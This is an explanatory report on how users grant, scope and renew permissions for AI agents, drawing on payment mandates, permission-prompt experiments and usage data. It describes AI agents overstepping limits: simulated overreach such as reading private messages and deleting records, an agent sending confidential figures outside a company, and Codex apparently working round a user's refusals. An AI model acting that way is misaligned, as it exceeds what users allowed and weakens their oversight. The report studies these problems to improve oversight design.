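If people forget their connections, a company could remind them of these connections or make them renew them. Open banking, in which customers let another company use their bank data or make payments from their account, has more experience with this than most fields. Assistants can now connect to bank accounts too. In May 2026, OpenAI let some US subscribers link theirs to ChatGPT through the company Plaid, according to Gulf News' *Users can track spending, subscriptions and investments inside ChatGPT*.

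Australia's Consumer Data Right lets people share data that their bank or energy company holds. Researchers tested designs for it before and after its introduction. One study, Consumer Data Standards' *Phase 2 CX Stream 3 Authenticate Notify Reauthorise*, looked at a notice sent to consumers every 90 days about their data sharing. The researchers found that consumers didn't expect the notice and were likely to ignore it. They recommended dropping such notices unless they had a purpose, and making consent simpler to renew.

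This seems to conflict with the Google survey, in which 95% of participants wanted an email reminder at least once a year. But those participants had just seen their own lists of connected apps, some of which surprised them. A reminder that arrives on an ordinary day is easier to overlook among other emails. It would probably work better if it gave specifics, such as "this assistant read 412 messages last month", and had a button to disconnect.

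The same Australian program also considered one-off consent, which allows a single collection of data. The Data Standards Body's *Consent Review Research Report* (2022) called the evidence "indeterminate" on whether people need a dashboard for managing their consents after giving a one-off consent. There may still be something to manage, since the company could hold the data after collecting it. The report found support for deleting data by default.

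These findings show how people respond to notices and dashboards, but not whether they could tell a one-off consent from a continuing one or say when a continuing one would end. The samples also limit what the findings can establish. Consumer Data Standards' *Phase 2 CX Stream 1 Consent Flow*, a companion study, had 31 participants and deliberately favored younger people and early adopters. The Australian Government (2024) has also amended the rules for the consent process since this research.

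The UK allows continuing consent for payments as well as data. In a variable recurring payment, a customer lets a company take varying amounts from a bank account without approving each payment, within agreed limits such as a maximum per payment and per month. Knowing the limits is therefore as important as knowing that the arrangement exists, including when an AI agent does the spending.

### Purchases made while the user is away

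Muse asks the user before every purchase and, according to Mint, can pay with a card number that works only once. This is close to a one-time permission. It doesn't help a user who wants an agent to buy concert tickets when they go on sale at 3 a.m., because the user would have to be awake to answer.

The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, which Google announced in September 2025, covers both situations. It uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has authorized. A checkout mandate covers the goods, and a payment mandate covers the money. If the user is present, they see the final basket and price and approve both. If the user will be away, the process in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* is longer:

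1. The agent repeats back what it thinks the user wants to buy and proposes limits.
2. A screen that doesn't rely on a language model shows these limits, and the user approves them, for example with a fingerprint. This creates "open" mandates.
3. The agent later finds a purchase that seems to fit and signs "closed" mandates for that exact basket and amount.
4. The shop checks the basket against the user's limits on goods, and the provider of the payment credential checks the amount and payee against the limits on payment. If anything fails, the purchase doesn't go through.

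A shop that is unsure whether it can meet the request can bring the user back to confirm. The limits can be quite detailed.

| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Merchant | Either of two named shops |
| Item | One pair of shoes, in red or blue |
| Amount | No more than $50 for each payment |
| Total budget | $400 |
| Repetition | Once a month, up to 12 times |
| Payment date | Within a set range of dates |
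| Expiry | The mandate stops working at a set time |

If a mandate allows up to *n* payments of at most *a* each, with a total budget of *B*, the most the agent can spend is the smaller of *n* × *a* and *B*. With the figures in the table, 12 payments of $50 would come to $600, but the budget limits spending to $400. At $50 a month, the budget runs out after eight months, although the user may remember the mandate as lasting a year.

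Several of these limits are optional. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, but doesn't require it, and a repeating mandate doesn't need a maximum number of payments. A monthly mandate with no expiry, budget or maximum number of payments would be a standing permission to spend.

Even the recommended expiry can be hard to choose. A sample mandate in AP2's documentation, for limited-edition sneakers, lasts one hour. Another example tells the agent to buy shoes when their price drops below $100, which could take an hour or three months. Ben had the same problem with his invoices, but here an overlong window leaves the agent able to spend money.

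A mandate for one purchase should also end once that purchase succeeds. To prevent duplicate purchases, AP2 forbids the agent from presenting another open mandate until it receives a rejection of the previous one. This rule depends partly on the agent obeying it, although the specification elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker.

Card networks are developing similar records. Mastercard worked with Google on a scheme called Verifiable Intent. According to *Agent Payments Protocol*, on the unofficial Universal Commerce Protocol Blog, in May 2026 they contributed it and AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, which replace passwords. A shared standard could give users the same limits with every shop and card, so they would only have to learn the rules once.

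The AP2 specification requires a screen that obtains the user's informed consent, but it includes no test of whether users understand the screen. Software can correctly enforce a $400 budget while the user believes that the limit is $50 in total, or that the mandate ended when the first pair of shoes arrived. In the Facebook survey, people understood specific lists much better than a vague sentence, which is some reason to expect that users will understand a mandate's amounts and items. There is less reason to expect that they will understand when it expires, because neither the Facebook nor the Google survey asked people to explain expiry.

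## Experiments on how people choose among agent permissions

An AP2 mandate saves the user from approving each purchase, but the user must decide before seeing the basket. Researchers have begun to compare these approaches in experiments with simulated or pre-recorded agents. The experiments mainly concern the breadth of permissions. They measure which permissions people choose and which actions get past them, but cover much less of what people understand.

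### Three ways to supervise the same day

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, made the most direct comparison. Yan recruited US adults online in August 2026, excluding anyone who worked in the software industry, and analyzed the decisions of 113 people. In a session of about 11 minutes, each person supervised a simulated assistant through a day of morning email and calendar tasks, an afternoon trip to the airport and evening travel paperwork. The assistant had no access to real accounts.

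The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's request, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, or actions beyond the request, such as buying a $25 lounge pass and reading the user's bank transactions. Participants saw a plain description of each action, including any amount or recipient, but had to work out for themselves whether the request required it.

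| Design | People | How it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | 34 | The participant allowed or denied all 18 actions |
| Automatic review | 44 | A language model allowed eight actions and sent ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions |
| Standing rules | 35 | The participant set four rules beforehand, which determined whether an action ran, stopped or needed approval |

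The four rules covered spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Participants set each rule to "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never". Five routine actions, such as searching the inbox for trip confirmations, fell outside all four rules and ran without a prompt.

Yan calls these standing rules because people set them once and the software applies them to later actions, but their lifetime was closer to that of a session grant. According to the setup page, "Never" would block that kind of action for the rest of the session, and the experiment covered only one session.

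### What got past each group

| | Approve each action | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action did (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), which meant about 1.4 more unrequested actions per person over the day. The rules also blocked 14.5 points less than automatic review did, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

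People who approved each action still allowed 94.1% of the required ones, and completion was also high in the other groups, so the designs did not limit overreach simply by blocking everything.

Yan predicted that the rules would save time and would match people's earlier preferences better than automatic review. The data supported neither prediction. The rules group answered seven fewer prompts than the people who approved everything, but setting the rules used up much of the time saved. The rules might well save time over weeks of use, because the setup time would matter less.

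### Where the 245 overreach actions went

The 35 people in the rules group faced seven overreach actions each, or 245 altogether.

| Rule that applied | Overreach actions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Ask me first" | 199 | Participants approved 133 and denied 66 |
| "Do it automatically" | 15 | All ran |
| "Never" | 31 | The software blocked all of them |

Of the 148 overreach actions that ran, 133 ran right after a participant pressed "Allow". Only 15 ran under a standing permission with nobody checking them, which is the usual worry about such permissions.

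Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "Ask me first", and 16 of the 35 people chose it for all four categories. This rule postpones the decision, so most people in the rules group still decided on actions one at a time. Only 26 rules made the decision in advance, which makes the experiment a weak test of firm standing rules. When a firm rule applied to overreach, it blocked the action in 31 of 46 cases, or 67%, slightly more than the 60% blocked by people who decided on each action separately. But few people set firm rules, and they may have been more cautious than the rest. Their "Never" rules also blocked 11 actions that the user had requested.

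"Ask me first" was often a sensible choice. Before the simulated day, Yan gave each participant two examples from each category and asked what the assistant should do. Someone might let it pay a small fee needed for a booking but never let it buy an optional extra, and no single rule about spending fits both answers. Participants in the rules group answered the two examples differently in 66 cases, and 53 of those became "ask" rules.

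Broad categories don't fully explain the result, though. In 22 cases, a participant answered "Never" twice or "Do it automatically" twice, but participants chose the matching rule in only 11 of them. Every attempt to access private information during the day was overreach, so "Never" would have had no downside for participants. Only ten of the 35 chose it, while 23 chose to be asked. Participants didn't know what the assistant would try, so keeping the decision open may have seemed safer.

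Other studies also suggest that people want to judge each case separately. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 students complete five tasks with the agent OpenClaw. How much the students wanted to be asked first varied by task and was highest for emailing a professor, at 4.65 on a five-point scale. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners' permission decisions also depended on the task and its risks.

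### Why the rules group approved more

People in the rules group were more likely to approve each of the seven overreach actions when the assistant asked.

| Overreach action | Approve each action | Automatic review | Standing rules, when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
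| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

These approvals account for the whole gap in protection. If the rules group had approved each kind of action as often as the people who decided on every action individually, it would have approved about 81 of its 199 prompts instead of 133. The rules would then have blocked about 61% of overreach, counting the 15 automatic actions, which is close to the 59.6% for individual approval.

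The last column exaggerates the difference because it leaves out people who had decided in advance. Anyone who had set private information to "Never" didn't see a prompt about private messages, so the people who did see one were probably more permissive than average. The gap is smaller but still large when everyone is counted. The assistant read private messages for 19 of the 35 people in the rules group (54%), including two who had allowed it automatically, and for 12 of the 34 who approved each action (35%). The headline difference of 20.1 points also counts everyone.

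Prompt fatigue doesn't explain the extra approvals either. The rules group saw far fewer prompts than people who were asked to approve every action, and about as many as those with automatic review. People who had just set up rules may have felt they had already been careful, and so looked less critically at the actions they were still asked to approve. Yan's experiment can't test this because participants weren't asked for their reasons.

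Some people also approved actions they had earlier ruled out. In the rules group, 56 overreach prompts concerned an action for which the participant had answered "Never" beforehand, and participants approved 24 of them. They may have changed their minds after seeing the details, since "read your private messages" can seem more reasonable while planning a trip.

Some approvals were probably not mistakes. Yan counted an action as overreach if the original request didn't call for it, whether or not the user would welcome it. Nearly everyone was happy for the assistant to call the airport, and a traveler who accepts $12 insurance may want it. The percentage of overreach blocked therefore measures how well a design holds the agent to the original request. It measures harm less reliably, though reading private messages and permanently deleting a work record are harder to see as helpful extras.

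### How far the result can be trusted

Participants had no money or privacy at stake, so they may have pressed "Allow" more casually than they would with their own bank account. The three designs also differed in several ways, including when people decided, how much each decision covered and how many prompts followed. The experiment can therefore show that one design did worse than another, but not which feature was responsible.

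Yan first assigned people to the designs at random, then recruited more people only for the rules group, because it was small. The extra recruitment doesn't seem to have created the result. Among the 94 people from the first round, the rules blocked 25.0 points less overreach than individual approval did, with an interval from 9.8 to 40.2 points.

But only 16 of those 94 people were in the rules group. If people were equally likely to be assigned to each design, a group that small would occur by chance well under 1% of the time. More people may have quit when they reached the extra setup page. Those who stayed might then have been more patient, or more inclined to go along with the assistant, than people in the other groups.

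Yan sorted the experiment's 18 actions into categories beforehand, but a real product would need software to categorize every tool. In a separate test of such software, a "Never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered, so users could set the right rule and still not get the protection it described.

### A permission with a boundary

A single rule for all spending has to cover both a taxi and a lounge pass. Yan suggests that narrower rules, based on details such as the recipient or the amount, might be easier to set in advance. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, built a system called ConLeash that offers rules of this kind. It sits between an agent and its tools, and when the user chooses "Always allow", it limits the permission to a boundary with four parts:

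- the input, or where the data comes from
- the destination, or where it goes
- the sensitivity of the data
- the effect, such as reading, writing or deleting

Suppose a user asks an agent to answer a customer's question about a product, and the agent tries to email the customer a brochure from the sales folder. An ordinary "Always allow" button for the email tool would let the agent later send any attachment to anyone. ConLeash instead offers choices that specify both where the attachment comes from and who receives it. If the user allows emails to this customer with non-sensitive files from the sales folder, that permission would not cover a later attempt to send the same customer a compressed archive of sensitive files from elsewhere on the computer.

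| Part of the boundary | What the user allowed | What the agent tries later | Within the boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Files in the sales folder | Files from the home folder | No |
| Destination | This customer | This customer | Yes |
| Sensitivity | Not sensitive | Sensitive | No |
| Effect | Sending | Sending | Yes |

ConLeash runs an action without asking only if all four parts fit within the same approved boundary. If *i*, *d*, *s* and *e* are the input, destination, sensitivity and effect of the new action, and the primed letters are those of the approved boundary, the condition is:

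(*i* ⊑ *i*′) and (*d* ⊑ *d*′) and (*s* ⊑ *s*′) and (*e* ⊑ *e*′)

The symbol ⊑ means "the same as or narrower than". A single file is narrower than its folder, and reading is narrower than reading and writing. In the example, two parts fail, so the user gets a new prompt. Compressing the files makes no difference, because ConLeash applies the sensitive label to the archive too.

Users can also write firm limits in ordinary language, such as a ban on sending files from outside the project folder to external recipients. If the user had written that rule, ConLeash would block the second email without asking, whatever else the user had approved.

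When an action falls outside every approved boundary, ConLeash asks the user, and the answer can become a new rule. It suggests a few versions of the rule, covering the exact file, its folder or a larger part of the project. It also asks the user when two equally specific rules conflict. These checks are deterministic, but they depend on a language model to classify the action first, and its errors can cause missed or unnecessary prompts.

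Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on 984 sequences of tool calls, most of them partly synthetic, and it caught 99.4% of the calls that should have led to a prompt or a block. They also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers, in which they had identified 291 boundary crossings. ConLeash caught 278 of them. Claude Code's auto mode, which checks whether an action is dangerous in itself, caught six. An ordinary "Always allow" permission caught none, because it covers a whole tool and so has no boundary to cross. The researchers had identified the crossings using ConLeash's own definition, which favored their system.

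### How 16 people used the boundaries

Li and colleagues then compared ConLeash with ordinary "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow" buttons in a study of 16 people, recruited through university departments and LinkedIn. Nine of the participants used AI agents at least daily. Each participant completed three tasks with each interface, and the researchers varied the order and which tasks went with which interface.

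The tasks replayed an agent's recorded actions, and in four of the six tasks the agent did more than the user had asked. In the email task, for example, the user asked the agent to send a project update to people at Acme Corp. The agent did so, then tried to send confidential revenue figures to two people outside the company.

Participants chose some form of "Always allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary buttons. Of the 16 participants, 15 chose it more often with ConLeash. With ConLeash, 41.9% of the agent's calls ran without a prompt because they fell within a boundary the user had already approved.

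The natural interpretation is that people are more willing to give a lasting permission when it covers less. The layout may also have contributed, because ConLeash offered several lasting permissions of different scope, while the ordinary prompt had one "Always Allow" button. Even someone choosing carelessly would have been more likely to pick a lasting permission in ConLeash.

The low figure for the ordinary buttons is also a little surprising, since 13 of the 16 participants said before the study that they used "Always Allow" simply to make prompts go away. They may have been more careful than usual because a researcher moderated each session over a video call.

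Participants also rated both interfaces on a five-point scale.

| Statement | ConLeash, median | Ordinary buttons, median |
|---|---|---|
| They understood what they were authorizing | 5 | 4 |
| They felt comfortable that later actions stayed within what they had intended | 5 | 3 |
| The prompts weren't too disruptive | 4 | 3 |
| They could decide quickly | 4 | 3 |

The ratings differed most on confidence about scope. Some of that confidence was justified, because ConLeash prompts the user again when an action crosses the boundary, while the ordinary permission doesn't. But participants were rating their own comfort, and nobody checked whether they could describe the boundary they had chosen.

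At the end, participants read four stories in which an "Always Allow" permission led to something the user hadn't intended. For each story, most participants said they had not expected the outcome, and the median level of concern was the highest on the scale. This was the closest the study came to testing comprehension, and it suggests that people underestimate how much ordinary permissions allow. The evidence is fairly weak because participants had just spent most of an hour with a tool designed to prevent such outcomes, and because they judged stories written to go wrong instead of predicting what a permission would allow.

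In another part of the study, participants wrote their own limits to protect particular files or prevent purchases. ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of the 48 limits. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague for it to enforce. People can evidently write firm prohibitions when they know what they want to protect, although here the researchers had told them what to protect.

ConLeash's rules can't express a time limit such as "allow for today", which Li and colleagues list as a limitation. Users can narrow what a permission covers but can't choose a date for it to end. If Ana used ConLeash, she could limit her assistant to reading messages in her travel folder, but she couldn't set that permission to end on Friday.

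### When to interrupt

A prompt's timing also affects how useful it is. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied this with 48 people from a university community, who supervised simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. In some trials participants checked the work only at the end, and in others the agent also stopped for checks along the way. The researchers set these stops using a model that compared the time a check takes with the time needed to find mistakes and redo the work.

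Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the checks during the task. Average completion time fell from 265 to 229 seconds (13.54%). Tasks with an early mistake took about 29% less time, but those with a late mistake took 4.5% more because the user had already stopped to check correct work.

In this experiment, the agent already had permission to act, and the prompts let users check for errors, such as whether it had picked the wrong item. Six of each person's seven trials contained a mistake, so a more reliable agent would need fewer checks. The preference for checks during the task therefore isn't evidence that people want to grant permission at every step.

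Many participants thought filling a shopping cart was trivial and expected few checks, even though agents often failed at it. People who set permission rules in advance may similarly choose "Do it automatically" for tasks that look simple, whether or not the agent is good at them.

### Standing rules or case-by-case approval?

Yan's standing rules gave weaker protection than individual approval, but participants in the ConLeash study liked standing permissions once boundaries were added. These results are compatible because Yan counted the actions that ran, while Li and colleagues counted the buttons people chose and asked how they felt. Li and colleagues don't report how many of the agent's out-of-bounds actions participants approved after a new prompt.

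The participants and the decisions also differed. Yan's participants worked outside the software industry and spent about 11 minutes on the task. Most participants in the ConLeash study used AI agents at least weekly, and they had an hour with a researcher present. Yan asked people to set a rule for a whole category before they had seen the assistant do anything. ConLeash participants saw a specific email or file first and then decided how far to extend the permission. Deciding that an agent may send sales brochures to one customer is easier than deciding what it may ever send to anyone.

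Bounded permissions would probably protect people better than ordinary "Always allow" permissions, but it is less clear that they would do better than approving each action. Suppose an agent attempts ten actions outside a boundary. With an ordinary "Always allow" permission for the tool, all ten run. ConLeash would catch nearly all of them and ask the user. In Yan's experiment, people approved between 40% and 67% of overreach prompts, depending on the design. At those rates, four to seven of the ten actions would still run. That is fewer than with "Always allow", but individual approval would also have prompted the user about all ten. The advantage of boundaries over individual approval would then be fewer prompts for ordinary work, unless fewer prompts also made people more careful, and Yan's results give no sign that they do.

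Individual approval wasn't very protective either, since people who looked at every action still let 40% of the overreach through. A firm prohibition works better when the user is sure about it, because it doesn't depend on how carefully they read a prompt later. But it may block something they want, as happened 11 times in Yan's experiment. For less certain cases, Yan suggests that software could detect repeated approvals for the same recipient and offer a rule covering only that person. This would combine a decision about a real case with a narrow standing permission, much as ConLeash does.

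Yan also recommends showing users what "Ask me first" commits them to. A product could show examples of actions that would trigger a prompt and estimate how often prompts would appear. Users who see that "Ask me first" postpones every decision might choose a firmer rule, or at least expect to keep paying attention.

### Choice, protection, confidence and comprehension

These studies contain four kinds of measure, and a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

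| Study | Choice | Protection | Confidence | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan | 81% of rules set to "ask" | Share of overreach actions blocked | Ratings of control and understanding | Not tested |
| Li and colleagues | "Always allow" in 46.3% and 13.3% of decisions | Software tests without participants | Ratings of scope and understanding | Whether participants expected four unwanted outcomes |
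| Zhou and colleagues | 81% preferred checks during the task | Not tested for permissions | Whether participants felt that checks prevented errors | Not tested |

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) also examined choice, asking people to imagine training a future assistant and decide what data it could share. The 203 participants had four options, ranging from always sharing to never sharing, according to *PrivacySIM* (2026). Their answers show what they would choose, but not whether they knew what each option does.

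Ratings of understanding should be treated as measures of confidence, because people can be sure and wrong. After the simulated day, Yan's participants rated whether they felt in control and whether they clearly understood what each decision allowed or denied. Neither rating differed reliably between the rules group and the others, even though more overreach got past the rules group. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found a similar problem among 36 people overseeing coding agents. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, but their success at finding defects varied substantially.

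No published experiment appears to have tested whether people know when task grants or other kinds of agent permission end. Yan's "Never" rule would have been a good one to test, because it lasted only for the rest of the session, according to the setup page, while "never" ordinarily means permanently. Someone who chose it for private information and forgot the explanation might expect the assistant to stay out of their messages the next morning, after the rule had expired.

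## What users report and how they approve in practice

Yan's participants supervised a simulated assistant in one short session, but people who use agents at work answer permission prompts for months, often under deadline, and develop habits. Researchers have asked some of these users how they handle prompts, and AI companies have published counts of what their users approve.

### What practitioners say they do

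For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 people to see how common the interviewees' habits were. The 107 respondents who had noticed agents asking for permission, or weren't sure whether they had, also answered questions about permissions.

When asked how well they understood agents' behavior, 73.0% of the 115 survey respondents chose full understanding, 24.3% partial and 0.9% none. Almost half of the interviewees, however, described partial or no understanding. The format may explain some of this difference, since ticking a box is easier than explaining to a researcher how an agent decides when to ask. The survey answers are also hard to reconcile with each other, because 62.6% of respondents had doubted whether agents were doing what they claimed. At least 41 respondents must therefore have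 reported both full understanding and such doubts.

The permission questions produced a mixed picture. Respondents could choose several answers.

| What respondents said about permission requests | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| They read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim requests | 33.6% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They refuse blanket permission and prefer to be asked each time | 22.4% |
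| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They check more carefully when the agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges | 76.6% |

Elsewhere in the survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, 22 percentage points more than said they read requests carefully. Some people may count themselves as attentive because they slow down for risky requests. That is sensible, but it works only if risky requests look risky. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them. It gives the example of a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, a command that looks routine but, like `npm test`, runs whatever the script contains.

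Respondents had clear views on how broad an agent's access should be. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access, 81.3% were more willing when the limits of the access were clear, and 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to their email or other personal information. The published results don't cover when a permission should end or when people think it ends. The closest is one interviewee's request for a permanent place to see which permissions are active. In the survey, 57.9% wanted lasting records or audit logs.

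These answers are self-reported, and Salerno and colleagues think the share who admitted becoming less careful, 33.6%, is probably too low. They recruited volunteers through professional contacts, Reddit and social media, so people with strong opinions about agents may be overrepresented.

### What "deny" covers

One interviewee, debugging with Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission, refused several requests. Codex then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee concluded that it had found a way around the refusals. It may instead have found another method that needed no permission, and the interviewee couldn't tell which.

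Salerno and colleagues point out that pressing "deny" can mean two things. A user who refuses to let an agent open a file of passwords may object only to that file and be happy for the agent to finish the job another way. Or the user may not want the agent to attempt anything that requires a password. The button records the same answer in both cases, and an agent built to look for alternatives will act as if the user objected only to the file.

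Claude Code partly lets users express the wider refusal, because it can present a plan for approval before it starts. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic interprets the difference as a sign that people scrutinize plans more closely. That is plausible, but a plan also contains many more choices to disagree with, and someone can reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design.

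Refusals differ in how long they last as well as how much they cover. If a refusal covers only one call, the agent may ask again a minute later, but a permanent refusal may block something the user needs next month.

### Choosing "always" for an imagined assistant

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 203 participants to imagine training a future assistant. Each participant answered 20 permission questions about requests such as booking travel or retrieving tax details. Each question had four possible answers, which combined a decision to allow or deny access with how long that decision would last.

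| | For this request | From now on |
|---|---|---|
| Share | "Yes, but ask me next time" | "Yes, always share" |
| Don't share | "No, but ask me next time" | "No, never share" |

No option on this list matches a task grant. Someone who is willing to share a passport number for every booking on one trip, but not afterward, has to choose between repeated prompts and a standing grant. Some of the people who chose "always" might have preferred an option in between.

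On average, participants chose "always share" for 33.8% of decisions and "never share" for 10.7%. "Always share" was most common for entertainment (55.6%) and least common for finance (22.2%). When a travel request involved email, as Ana's did, 34.4% of answers were "always share" and 50.8% were "yes, but ask me next time".

In five of the 20 questions, the assistant also asked for data that the task didn't need. For the ordinary questions, 82.8% of participants chose "always" at least once, compared with 74.4% for these five. The share who chose "never" at least once rose from 68.0% to 78.8%. Having fewer questions of this kind gave participants fewer chances to choose either answer, which could explain at least part of the fall in "always" but not the rise in "never". The rise suggests that many people noticed the unnecessary requests and objected to them.

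Whether people noticed made a large difference. In another part of the study, participants selected the data they thought a task required, so the researchers could compare those beliefs with the permissions.

| Data requested | Always | Yes, ask next time | No, ask next time | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary, and the participant thought so | 41.8% | 47.1% | 4.9% | 6.1% |
| Necessary, but the participant thought it wasn't | 31.1% | 36.0% | 15.2% | 17.7% |
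| Unnecessary, but the participant thought it was needed | 30.2% | 48.2% | 12.0% | 9.5% |
| Unnecessary, and the participant thought so | 16.6% | 21.0% | 21.1% | 41.4% |

When people wrongly believed that a task needed some data, they agreed to share it 78% of the time, and 30% of the time they agreed permanently, which turned a mistake about one request into a standing grant. Participants also chose "always share" in about one in six cases where they had correctly judged the data unnecessary. Some of this data was probably harmless enough that they didn't mind sharing it. For example, participants shared the name of an online workspace in 88.9% of the cases where the task didn't require it.

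People with very different beliefs can make the same choice. Suppose three people choose "always share" when an assistant asks to use their email for a trip. One knows that the permission will last until it is withdrawn, and wants that. Another thinks it will end when the trip is over. The third hasn't thought about how long it will last and just wants fewer questions, which is the reason most ConLeash participants gave for using "Always Allow". All three count equally toward the 34.4%.

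Participants' beliefs about "always" are even harder to infer because the scenario was imagined. No assistant went on to use the permissions, so participants never saw what "always" led to. They could also have read "always" as covering only the travel tool in the question, or any tool that later requested the same data. To find out, the researchers would have had to ask them what the assistant could do the following month.

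People's general attitudes to privacy aren't enough to predict which permissions they choose, either. Participants who named travel as an area of concern chose "always" for travel less often than participants as a whole (20.3% vs. 36.0%). For finance, the two figures were almost identical (22.4% vs. 22.2%). *PrivacySIM*, which drew on these answers and four other studies, found that stated attitudes alone were often not the best predictor of what people would share.

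### Why a 97% approval rate is hard to interpret

Companies can count what people do with real agents, so they don't have to rely on what users remember or imagine they would do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and the company's August 2026 figure is 97%. Anthropic argues that such a high rate suggests many users click by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

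Both explanations fit the number. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that a typical Claude Code session has about four turns and that each user message leads to about ten actions, or roughly 40 actions per session. If a quarter of those needed approval, there would be 10 prompts per session and 1,000 over 100 sessions. Suppose 30 of those 1,000 prompts are for harmful actions, and two users each deny 30 prompts. One reads every prompt and denies exactly the harmful ones. The other reads none and denies 3% at random.

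| | Careful user | Inattentive user |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions denied | 30 | About 1 |
| Harmful actions approved | 0 | About 29 |
| Harmless actions denied | 0 | About 29 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

In general, if *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, and the user approves a share *p* of the harmless requests and *q* of the harmful ones, then:

approval rate = (1 − *h*) × *p* + *h* × *q*

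Anthropic's figure is the left side of this equation. The user's protection depends on *q*, which nobody can calculate without knowing *h* and *p*.

Some evidence indicates that most requests really are acceptable. OpenAI tested its automatic reviewer for Codex on user-approved requests to leave the sandbox, taken from its own staff's work in March 2026. The reviewer accepted 99.1% of them. Unlike a person, it doesn't approve requests out of boredom, so its agreement with the staff suggests that most of their approvals were reasonable. But it could also miss the same risks they do, and a company's own engineers may give an agent safer work than the public does.

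The approval rate also excludes actions that run without a prompt. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permissions, so most actions in those sessions aren't counted. Commands that a saved rule already allows aren't counted either.

### Growing used to prompts

Measuring *q* requires knowing which requests are harmful. To measure it, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect.

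Of 1,053 testers shown a dangerous command, only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The automatic check in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

That decline is consistent with habituation, which means paying less attention to a prompt because one has seen it many times. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said that the agent kept asking for similar permissions and "after that, I stopped caring". But people who click quickly also get through more prompts, so part of the decline may occur because those who reached the fiftieth prompt were faster to begin with.

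The testers also had less reason to care than people working on their own code, and Anthropic published the result to support a change to its product. Even so, 13.6% is very low for a command chosen to look dangerous. Nearly half of Salerno's respondents said they read requests carefully. If they all did, and noticed such a command, nearly half would have caught it. The testers were different people, but the gap is wide enough to justify skepticism about how much attention users say they pay.

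Habituation can be reasonable. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and reading each one properly takes five extra seconds. A user would then spend about 83 extra minutes reading for every harmful request they caught. Most people won't do that, particularly if they adopted the agent to save time. But the harmful prompt looks like the other 999, so they can easily miss it.

It also matters for how long a permission lasts. Tired users are tempted by the button that takes the most reading to understand, so they may choose the longest grant on the screen with the least attention. None of these studies tested this directly, but only three of the 16 people in the ConLeash study said they read prompts carefully.

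Reduced attention and growing trust can look the same in usage records. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code users who signed up after September 19, 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

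Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions is evidence for this, since people who had stopped paying attention wouldn't interrupt more. But many interruptions have little to do with permission. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive.

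The experienced users are also unusual, because reaching 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published meant averaging about five a day. They may have wanted more automation from the beginning. The records don't show whether individual users changed their behavior over time, and they can't show whether a user who turned on automatic approval knew how long it would stay on.

### Treating past approvals as preferences

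Salerno and colleagues warn against products that learn from users' answers and stop asking when people approve nearly everything. Their interviewees described approving requests because they were in a rush or had seen too many, and one had almost abandoned review to meet a three-hour deadline. Software that learned from those approvals would apply rushed or weary decisions to every later project.

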